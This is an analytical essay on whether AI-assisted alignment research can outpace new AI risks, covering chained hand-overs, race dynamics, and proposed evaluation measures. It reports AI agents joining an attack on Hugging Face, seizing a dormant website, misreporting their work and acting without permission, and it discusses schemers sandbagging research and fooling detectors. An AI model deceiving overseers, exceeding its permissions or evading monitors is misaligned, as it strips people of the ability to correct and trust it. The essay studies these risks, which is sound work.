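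That reply was stronger in 2023, when most people used a language model by asking a question and reading the answer. Some of Drexler's critics also point out that all copies of a model have the same training and receive the same upgrades, which makes them more like one agent than a market of competing services. OpenAI's agents cooperated easily in the attack on Hugging Face, which gives the critics some support.

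Drexler was right about the order in a narrow sense, since the public had language models that answered questions before it had ones that worked alone for days. But only a few years separated the two, and developers used the same kind of model for both. Nobody built up a stock of superintelligent-level services before agents arrived, so the premise he stated in 2019 has held up poorly. His argument might still work with the weaker premise that AI systems become very useful for safety work before they can escape human control.

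### Useful before dangerous

Carlsmith defends something like this weaker premise in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. In the safety loop, AI systems help people make AI safe, so people can safely use more capable systems, which can do still more safety work. He is most frightened by scenarios in which the capability loop speeds up greatly while safety work still depends on people.

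People can run the safety loop only while AI systems can do a lot of good safety work but can't cause a catastrophe, either because they lack the ability or because people have closed off the opportunities. Carlsmith calls this window a "sweet spot".

He expects such a period to exist. An AI system able to take control from people could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. It would probably need to do this research at some point, because after seizing power, it would face its own alignment problem when it built more capable successors. So somebody will probably have AI capable of expert alignment research for at least a while before people lose control.

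This argument shows that the research ability arrives no later than the danger, but not that it arrives earlier. If both appeared in the same generation of models, people would have no time to use the help before they needed it. Current models provide better evidence. By 2026, AI agents had trained several known failures out of other models, while Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Help with crisp tasks therefore seems to have arrived before the danger. The same generation of agents did badly at research without a clear score, so nobody yet knows whether help with fuzzy tasks will also arrive in time.

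A company could also have a system capable of superb alignment research for a year and get very little of that research from it. Alignment is a young field, as Carlsmith notes, so developers have few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback. They may not do the tedious work of adapting a model to the job. A scheming system might hold back its best work or sabotage it.

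Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing safety work over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. A more capable system would do the research better, but people would have more trouble telling whether they could trust it. On this view, developers should try to hand the work over early, when models are just good enough to do it.

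### One generation helping the next

In 2022, the researcher Jan Leike proposed the best-known plan for using the window, which is to aim for a "minimum viable product" for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike used it to mean an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. OpenAI adopted the idea the following year. Episode *24* (2023) of AXRP, a podcast on AI-safety research, describes the company's new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which gave itself four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, but the idea has survived.

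Carlsmith argues that if people could work out how to build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build a safe system at the level of a top human researcher, which is no harder, and then finish the job with its help. So this indirect route is open whenever the direct one is, and it may be open in other cases too. The argument seems right about what is possible, but in practice the indirect route gives people another chance to make a mistake, because they might trust a research system that is subtly wrong.

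One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post linking to Leike's proposal, is optimistic about alignment largely because of such systems, but thinks delegating the work to them could still fail in many ways. The commenter considers getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as having people do alignment research themselves. The two efforts overlap a good deal, because people who do a lot of alignment research also learn how to automate it.

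In 2025, Josh Clymer, another AI-safety researcher, set out a version of the plan with many steps. He illustrated it in the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* with an imaginary AI system that imitates a trusted human researcher:

1. People build a system that does what the researcher would do in three months of work, and they check that it isn't just pretending to behave well.
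2. Many copies of this system work together to build and test one that can do six months of the researcher's work.
3. The new system builds one that can do a year's work, and so on.

After seven doublings, the system can do 32 years of work. Clymer picked this example because it is easy to discuss, but he expected developers to train AI agents mainly on tasks with checkable answers. He expected those agents to train their successors in much the same way until they found a better method.

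Small steps help because each new system does work fairly similar to what its predecessor tested it on. But one critic doubts that many copies working for three months each can replace one researcher working for six. Some work has to happen in sequence, and a worker who takes over from another lacks much of what the first one understood. The critic adds that the organisation Ought tried dividing work roughly like this years ago, without success.

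Another objection is that people can't restrain the later systems. Clymer agrees, but he claims that justified trust can pass from each system to its successor even though control can't. At each step, a system can supervise its successor on short tasks but has to trust it with the much longer task of building the next one. His claim is plausible if every system in the chain really wants to keep its successors safe, so it matters a great deal how people find out whether the early ones do.

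Suppose developers find signs of scheming in one of the early systems. If they train the system until the signs disappear, they may only teach it to hide them. Another commenter suggests keeping the detector out of training and using it to choose between models that developers have trained in different ways. For example, if half of the candidate models scheme, and the detector catches 80% of the schemers without ever accusing an honest model, then the chance that a model which passes is a schemer is

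0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 17%

instead of 50%. This is a big improvement for one choice, but 17% is still far too high for a system that will build all the later ones. Developers who keep trying new training methods until a model passes will also, more slowly, tend to find models that fool the detector.

### Ten hand-overs

Like a chain of helpers, the plan works only if every step works. For ten independent hand-overs that each succeed 95% or 99% of the time, the chances that all of them succeed are

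0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A method that works 95% of the time at each step fails somewhere in the chain about 40% of the time. Even at 99%, the chain fails about one time in ten, which is a high risk if failure means permanent loss of control. A mistaken safety assessment that nobody notices also counts as a failure.

Real hand-overs wouldn't be independent, which could help or hurt. If the 5% chance of failure reflects only doubt about whether the basic method works, either all ten hand-overs succeed or the first one fails, so the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time. People would also learn most of what they needed to know at the first step, while the systems were still weak, if a failure there was visible.

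The risk could also change from one step to the next. If each generation does better safety work than the last, so that the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves each time, all ten hand-overs succeed about 90% of the time. But the systems also become harder to judge, which could push the risk up. If it starts at 1% and grows by half at every step, the tenth hand-over fails 38% of the time and the whole chain succeeds only about 27% of the time. So a very good record over the first few generations is weaker evidence about the later ones than it seems.

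Clymer hopes that later systems will repair earlier mistakes. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but falls out after a large one. If AI systems notice and fix four out of five failures in time, the failure rate per hand-over drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten hand-overs succeed rises from 60% to 90%. Such repair would probably work best for honest mistakes. A system whose goals had changed might not see the change as something to repair, and if all its copies had changed in the same way, none of them would object.

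### Handing over by degrees

Conitzer objects that fully automating alignment research is "a contradiction in terms". His objection applies to this plan once people stop taking part, because they can no longer correct the system they leave in charge. He allows one possible exception, an AI system that could simulate human beings faithfully and so keep getting something like human advice, but nobody can build that now. If people are going to let AI improve itself anyway, he thinks an automated alignment process is better than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

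One reply is that people don't have to stop taking part in the research all at once. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in making sure the research is safe and good. AI systems could do research at the level of the best human experts long before that. People could review the work as it came in and step in only when they found a problem, so they wouldn't hold it up. Redwood Research also expects people to hand over some tasks completely well before they hand over everything. They might first let AI systems run experiments, and later let them choose which ones to run, but still decide for themselves whether to release a new model.

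This answers a good part of Conitzer's objection, since people can take back a task they handed over too soon. But the final step remains, and people could take it without noticing. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day and a hundred reviewers spend half an hour on each task they check. In an eight-hour day they can check 1,600 tasks, or 16%. If the agents become ten times as productive, the same reviewers can check only 1.6%. People still approve every release, but they have seen hardly any of the work behind it.

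How long people can usefully stay involved also depends on what the AI systems become. Conitzer describes three possibilities. AI might become a much stronger version of what exists today, still working mainly through computers. It might run factories and robots but still reason in ways people can follow. Or it might understand the world so differently that people couldn't give it useful feedback even if it asked, much as a dog can't advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Gradual hand-over suits the first two fairly well. Under the third, people can judge less with each generation of AI. Conitzer doesn't know of anyone who has worked out which to expect.

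### Which research speeds up more

Even if every hand-over works, the safety loop has to keep up with the capability loop. Capability researchers have an advantage because they can often measure progress with a single number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. Carlsmith calls this "number go up" research.

Conitzer, as an ordinary user, tried automating a small piece of capability research. He asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could with the computing power it had, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. The trial shows how much of the routine work AI can already do, and AI companies have far more computing power than Conitzer had. It doesn't show that AI can build a better successor, because the new model was poor, as one would expect given its small size.

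Some safety research also has a measurable score to improve, as the agents' work on known failures did. But some of the most important safety questions, such as whether a test will still be valid for the next model, have no score. Other experiments will be slow or expensive. Carlsmith points out that if the usual early stage of training produced scheming models, researchers would have to repeat that compute-intensive stage many times to find an alternative.

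Carlsmith also gives reasons to think the gap may be smaller than it looks. Capability research takes judgement and imagination as well as measurement, and AI agents that cheat on tests or flatter their users cause problems there too. Companies want AI to do biology and other sciences in which good work is hard to score, so they have a strong commercial reason to get better at judging it, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. He worries, however, that AI may automate AI research before it automates other sciences, and that methods developed for biology could then arrive when much of the time for safety work has gone.

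A simple calculation shows how much a small difference in automation can matter. If people still have to do a share *h* of some research, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast as people could, then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Let *k* be 20. If people have to do 5% of capability research, AI makes that research about ten times as fast. If they have to do 20% of safety research, because more of it needs human judgement, AI makes it only about four times as fast. Suppose that without AI help, a dangerous system would arrive in ten years and the safety work needed for it would take eight, leaving two years to spare. With AI help, the system arrives in just under one year and the safety work takes just under two, so the safety work finishes about a year too late.

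All of these numbers are invented, and with other numbers the help arrives in time. But the example shows that to judge whether it will, we need to know how much AI speeds up capability research as well as safety research. The example also depends on companies putting enough AI systems to work on safety. According to the non-profit 80,000 Hours, AI companies say they will redirect resources to alignment and security when AI starts to speed up their research. As of October 2025, none had committed a particular share of its AI labour to this work. Companies will be most tempted to put that labour into their next model instead when their competitors are also speeding up.

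### Making the window longer

Developers can also give safety work more time by slowing capability research. In the example above, a one-year pause in capability research would be just long enough, provided AI systems kept doing safety research during it. If developers stopped using their AI systems altogether, people would have done only about five of the eight years' work by the time the dangerous system arrived. So a pause is worth much more once AI can do good safety research, and more still if people can safely keep using it.

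Carlsmith thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable even if alignment research were largely automated, because doing that research frantically in the middle of an explosion in capabilities would be very dangerous. But he is pessimistic about long worldwide pauses, which is one of his main reasons for wanting to automate the research.

By late 2026, researchers were discussing slowing down as a practical question. Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. Several new companies were openly pursuing it. Conitzer notes that Anthropic, in a 2026 post on AI that builds its own successors, encouraged people to work out how to slow or pause the technology. In October he attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI-safety non-profit, where a working group tried to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. Members'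 proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems, and one person left the group because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so much because people were picturing quite different outcomes. His own condition is that people first become clear about what might happen. His impression is that even enthusiasts for automated alignment research don't feel ready for self-improving AI today.

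Conitzer then uses a two-developer game to ask whether competing developers would hold back. A developer gains 1 by starting the process, and each process started does expected damage *r* to both developers. If the damage from the two processes adds up, starting changes a developer's result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does.

| Expected damage *r* | Best choice for each developer | Result for each if both start | Result for each if neither starts |
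|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Start | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Start | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3/2 | Don't start | −2 | 0 |

At 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers start, though both would be better off if neither did. At 3/2, starting is a bad choice even for a completely selfish developer.

Partial success at safety research could do harm by making a race look worthwhile, unless developers also have some way of holding each other back. Suppose AI helps to halve the expected damage, *r*, from 3/2 to 3/4. Developers who would have held back now start, and each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0. Both developers starting is better than neither starting only if *r* is below 1/2.

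A second such process may not add to the risk, however, because perhaps either all of them would end in disaster or none would. With *r* at 3/2, each developer then prefers to hold back if the other does, but to start if the other starts, since the danger is already present and holding back would only forgo the benefits. Conitzer compares this to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is lighting candles anyway, the other is no safer for not lighting any.

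He suspects the truth lies between these two cases. If a second process adds a fraction *s* of the damage done by the first, joining a rival who has already started is worthwhile whenever *sr* is less than 1. With *r* at 3/2, that means whenever *s* is below two-thirds. This makes an agreement to wait easier to keep, because neither side would want to break it if each was confident that the other was keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides would want to break it even then, so somebody would have to enforce it.

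Conitzer also warns that there may be no clear starting point. AI already does part of the work of building its successors, and each increase in its share may look much like the last. Developers who want to be able to hold back would have to agree on a limit beforehand.

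## What evidence would show which way the balance tips

Developers who want to agree on a limit beforehand need something to measure, and so does anyone who wants to test Drexler's claim. Much of the cited evidence fits both sides, because Drexler's supporters and critics can both expect AI agents to repair known failures and new models to misbehave in new ways. They disagree about how the balance between repairs and new failures will change as models become more capable.

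### Seven measures

| Measure | What to count | Favours Drexler's claim | Favours the critics | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures opened and closed | Kinds of failure that appear or disappear with each new model, weighted by severity | More severe kinds disappear than appear | More severe kinds appear than disappear | A better test can make an old failure look new |
| Lasting repairs | Share of repaired failures that stay rare in the next model | High, or repairs get cheaper to repeat | Failures return and cost as much to repair again | The next model may recognise the old test |
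| Error overlap | How often models from different developers make the same mistake, beyond chance | Low on safety work, even for the best models | Rises as models improve | Ordinary test questions may differ from safety work |
| Planted errors | Share that reviewers catch in AI-written safety research | Stays high as the writing models improve | Falls, even with better AI help | Natural errors may be harder to catch |
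| Unseen finished research | How well agents continue projects whose results they don't know | Agents match researchers on fuzzy decisions | Agents match them only on crisp tasks | The original result may be wrong |
| Incidents | Severity and time to detection, per million tasks | Harm per task falls faster than use grows | Total harm grows, or detection slows | Nobody counts incidents that nobody detects |
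| AI labour for safety | Share of AI computing that goes to safety work | Rises as AI speeds up research | Falls when competition gets harder | Developers can relabel other work as safety |

To count failures fairly, researchers have to run new tests on old models. Suppose a new audit finds twelve kinds of failure in the latest model. If nine of them also turn up in its predecessor, only three are new, and the other nine were found because testing improved.

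OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows why repairs need separate attention. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both kinds of failure were already known. OpenAI had probably trained the predecessor against them, and if so, the improvement didn't last. But OpenAI's tests caught the problem, and the company cancelled the release.

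A repair doesn't have to last if people can repeat it with little work. If a failure takes 60 hours of AI work to train away in one model and six in the next, the trend supports Drexler's view, even though the failure keeps coming back.

Companies should report the full range of their detection times, because an average or median can mislead. If a company detects nine incidents within 15 minutes and a tenth after seven months, the average is about three weeks and the median is at most 15 minutes. Anthropic did take about seven months to find one of its break-ins. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's new monitoring flagged a September incident within 15 minutes, and in a replay of the Hugging Face records it raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is weaker evidence because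 OpenAI already knew what had happened.

Spending is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. A company that monitored everything at that rate would use a sixth of its total computing for monitoring, and could report this as a large share of spending on safety without doing any research on how to make the next model safe.

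### Planting errors in safety research

Bowkis and colleagues, who worry that reviewers will miss errors in AI-written safety research, suggest a way to find out. A red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team tries to catch them with AI help. They give only this outline, but a full test could work like this:

1. Researchers collect 400 AI-written papers on the safety of current models and repeat the main experiments, so that they know which results hold up.
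2. The red team picks 100 of the sound papers at random and has an agent add an error to each that changes its conclusion. Some errors are crisp, such as a mistake in the code. Others are fuzzy, such as an unjustified claim that a result for a small model also applies to a large one.
3. The red team records where each error is and how much it matters. This record is the ground truth.
4. Reviewers look for errors without knowing which papers contain them. Some work alone, some have an AI assistant from the developer whose model wrote the papers, and some have an assistant from another developer. The researchers assign them at random.
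5. The researchers repeat the test with each new generation of models, as both writers and assistants.

The reviewers who work alone are the main comparison group. Including human-written papers with similar errors would show whether AI-written papers are harder to check. The papers without planted errors would show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

If reviewers with AI assistants caught no more of the fuzzy errors than reviewers without them, or caught fewer with each AI generation, that would count against Drexler. His critics would have a weaker case if assisted reviewers kept catching nearly all the errors, including the fuzzy ones, without rejecting many sound papers. One good result wouldn't be enough, because with 100 planted errors, an observed catch rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 94%.

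The test would also give a rough estimate of the errors that nobody noticed. Software engineers use a similar calculation, called error seeding:

total natural errors ≈ natural errors found / share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 75 of the 100 planted errors and also find 30 that nobody planted, there are probably about 40 natural errors, of which 10 remain. This estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch, because training tends to remove the easy ones. If reviewers catch only 25% of natural errors, there are 120 of them, and 90 remain.

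The red team could also put the same hidden assumption into 30 papers and ask reviewers for an overall safety assessment. A reviewer who found the assumption in one paper and lowered their confidence only in that paper would have missed that the same error affects the other 29.

### Replaying finished projects

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a test of whether agents can do research. Researchers would give an agent the working records of a finished project, such as drafts, meeting notes and code, up to a certain point. The agent would continue from there, and the researchers would compare its work with what people do from the same point. The project must have finished after the agent's training data ends, or that data may include the result.

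A replay is probably most informative when it stops at decisions that no score can settle. For example, after a small experiment produces a surprising result, the agent has to decide whether to repeat it, change direction or give up, and then explain what the evidence implies. Kirgis and colleagues also used unpublished research, but they started their agents from a question, so an early mistake could spoil everything that followed. A replay can instead test the same agent at ten separate decisions.

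The comparison group should be experienced researchers who don't know the project and have the same records, time and computing budget. The ground truth is what the project eventually found, preferably after someone else has repeated it. Researchers can also ask both groups to predict each later result before they see it, and score the predictions:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. If an agent gives a repair a 90% chance of working on a larger model and the repair fails, the agent gets a penalty of 0.81. A person who said 60% gets a penalty of 0.36.

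Predictions can also test how well agents combine correlated evidence, which Bowkis and colleagues consider one of the hardest parts of a safety assessment. Suppose five repairs each have an 80% chance of working on a larger model. The chance that all five work is about 33% if they succeed or fail independently, but close to 80% if they all depend on the same assumption. An agent that answers 33% in both cases hasn't accounted for how the repairs are related.

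If several generations of agents could run experiments but remained far worse than people at choosing and interpreting them, that would count against Drexler. If agents instead chose and interpreted experiments as well as experienced researchers, and were correct about as often as they claimed to be, his critics would have to explain that result.

The original researchers may have been wrong, in which case an agent could lose marks for a better answer. Good records may come mostly from projects that worked. An agent that never abandoned a project would then seem to have good judgment, so the test should include abandoned projects. The newest models can be tested on the fewest projects, because little research has been finished since their training cutoff. For a related experiment, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models, but the results would then be weaker evidence about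 the models people want to rely on.

### Why nobody can calculate the balance yet

These tests would narrow the dispute, but nobody could combine their results into a single figure today, whichever meaning of "more" they chose. The largest gap in the evidence is harm that nobody has noticed. Suppose AI help has removed 100 units of expected harm, and the new problems on record add 20. If people notice 80% of the new harm, its true amount is 25 units, and AI has reduced harm by 75 units overall. If they notice 10%, the true amount is 200 units, and AI has increased harm by 100 units overall.

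Records of known incidents are also incomplete because developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026. The company had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI officials knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German website but chose not to disclose it, later saying that it wasn't a security incident. The company warned that the six reports don't show how often its models misbehave.

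Two months later, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anyone calculating the balance would have to choose a number, but the figure of 80 comes from an accusation in a lawsuit and the six were a first set of examples, so the true number could be quite different from both.

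Developers also choose most of the tests for their own systems, run them and decide what counts as a pass, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Even an honest developer may stop looking for problems once its tests give a good result.

Success on weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models write out their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A method that works for this reason could fail on a model that does neither. Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on only one benchmark, and the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

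### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce similar structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

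The proposal asks developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that it also recommends live monitoring and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside the company or by customers.

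Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could stop the run. This resembles Drexler's rule that one objection should be enough, although all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that these managers' performance reviews would consider safety. It also says that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as grading another model or producing its training data.

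These records would supply data for several of the measures. Monitoring alerts would give detection times, and unaltered transcripts would let investigators recount incidents with better methods. Tracing would be especially useful because it could show whether a fault in a model that helped with training had spread to its successor. Outsiders could use the data only if OpenAI published them or gave evaluators access.

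Safety cases would be easier to check against outcomes if they gave the probability of a serious incident as a number instead of using a phrase such as "low risk". Suppose a company writes safety cases for ten training runs, each putting the chance of a serious incident at 1%, and two of the runs have one. If the estimates were right and the runs independent, the chance of two or more incidents would be less than 0.5%, so the company was probably overconfident.

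In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and both companies then began such programmes.

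Anthropic's scheme gives evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started getting access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove details in a few categories, such as customer data, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

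METR could supply incident counts that Anthropic didn't select, and check the company's risk ratings against the evidence behind them. It could also count the incidents that Anthropic's own reviews missed, which would give some idea of how many remain unnoticed.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will examine models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings. Its work could show when in training a failure appears.

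The evaluators' access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. A safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such schemes and that it expects to deepen them. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the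 scheme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

For measuring trends, regular reports matter as much as deep access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months. METR now works inside both companies, which makes the companies' results easier to compare, but a weakness in METR's methods would affect both. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a call for companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would help with such correlated errors.

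Comparing more developers would require common rules about what counts as an incident. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. Its planned work includes rules for reporting incidents and accreditation for auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that California has also passed laws setting up a framework for outside evaluation and audits.

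Evaluators depend on AI help too. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents doing their analysis often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident. Evaluators could measure this problem by checking a random sample of their AI agents' findings by hand and publishing the error rate for each new model. If the rate fell even as the models under investigation became more capable, that would be direct evidence for Drexler's claim.

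### From present systems to superintelligent-level ones

All of this evidence would come from present systems or their near successors, while Drexler's claim is about systems better than any human expert. Researchers could extrapolate a trend from one to the other, but a few generations may not be enough to show its shape. Suppose reviewers miss 4%, 6% and 9% of planted errors in three successive generations. Five generations later, they will miss 68% if the share keeps growing by half each time, but about 22% if it grows by 2.5 percentage points each time. For the next generation, the forecasts are 13.5% and 11.5%, and it would take roughly a thousand planted errors to tell them apart.

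Researchers can also study the gap in ability between overseer and system before superintelligence exists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't. Non-experts judge the work with AI help, and researchers check their answers against the expert's. If the help works across small and large gaps in expertise, it is more likely to work when nobody is an expert. The comparison is imperfect because the experts in these tests understand the work in human terms, and a superintelligent system may use ideas that no person has.

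An explanation of why a method works would be a stronger reason to expect it to work on future models. A proof checker applies the same rules no matter how capable the system that wrote the proof is, so its success on today's proofs is good evidence that it will work on future ones. Nobody has a comparable explanation for repairs that lower a model's deception score. Researchers could look for one by predicting, before each new model exists, which repairs will still work on it. If a theory made correct predictions for several generations of models, its predictions about the next generation would deserve some trust, though its predictions about much more advanced models would deserve less.

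Without predictions made in advance, either side can explain away almost any result. If AI-assisted reviewers do badly, Drexler's supporters can reply that better AI will help reviewers more. If the reviewers do well, critics can reply that better AI will be harder to check. Both replies are reasonable, and each is a prediction about the next generation of AI that people can write down now and test when it arrives.
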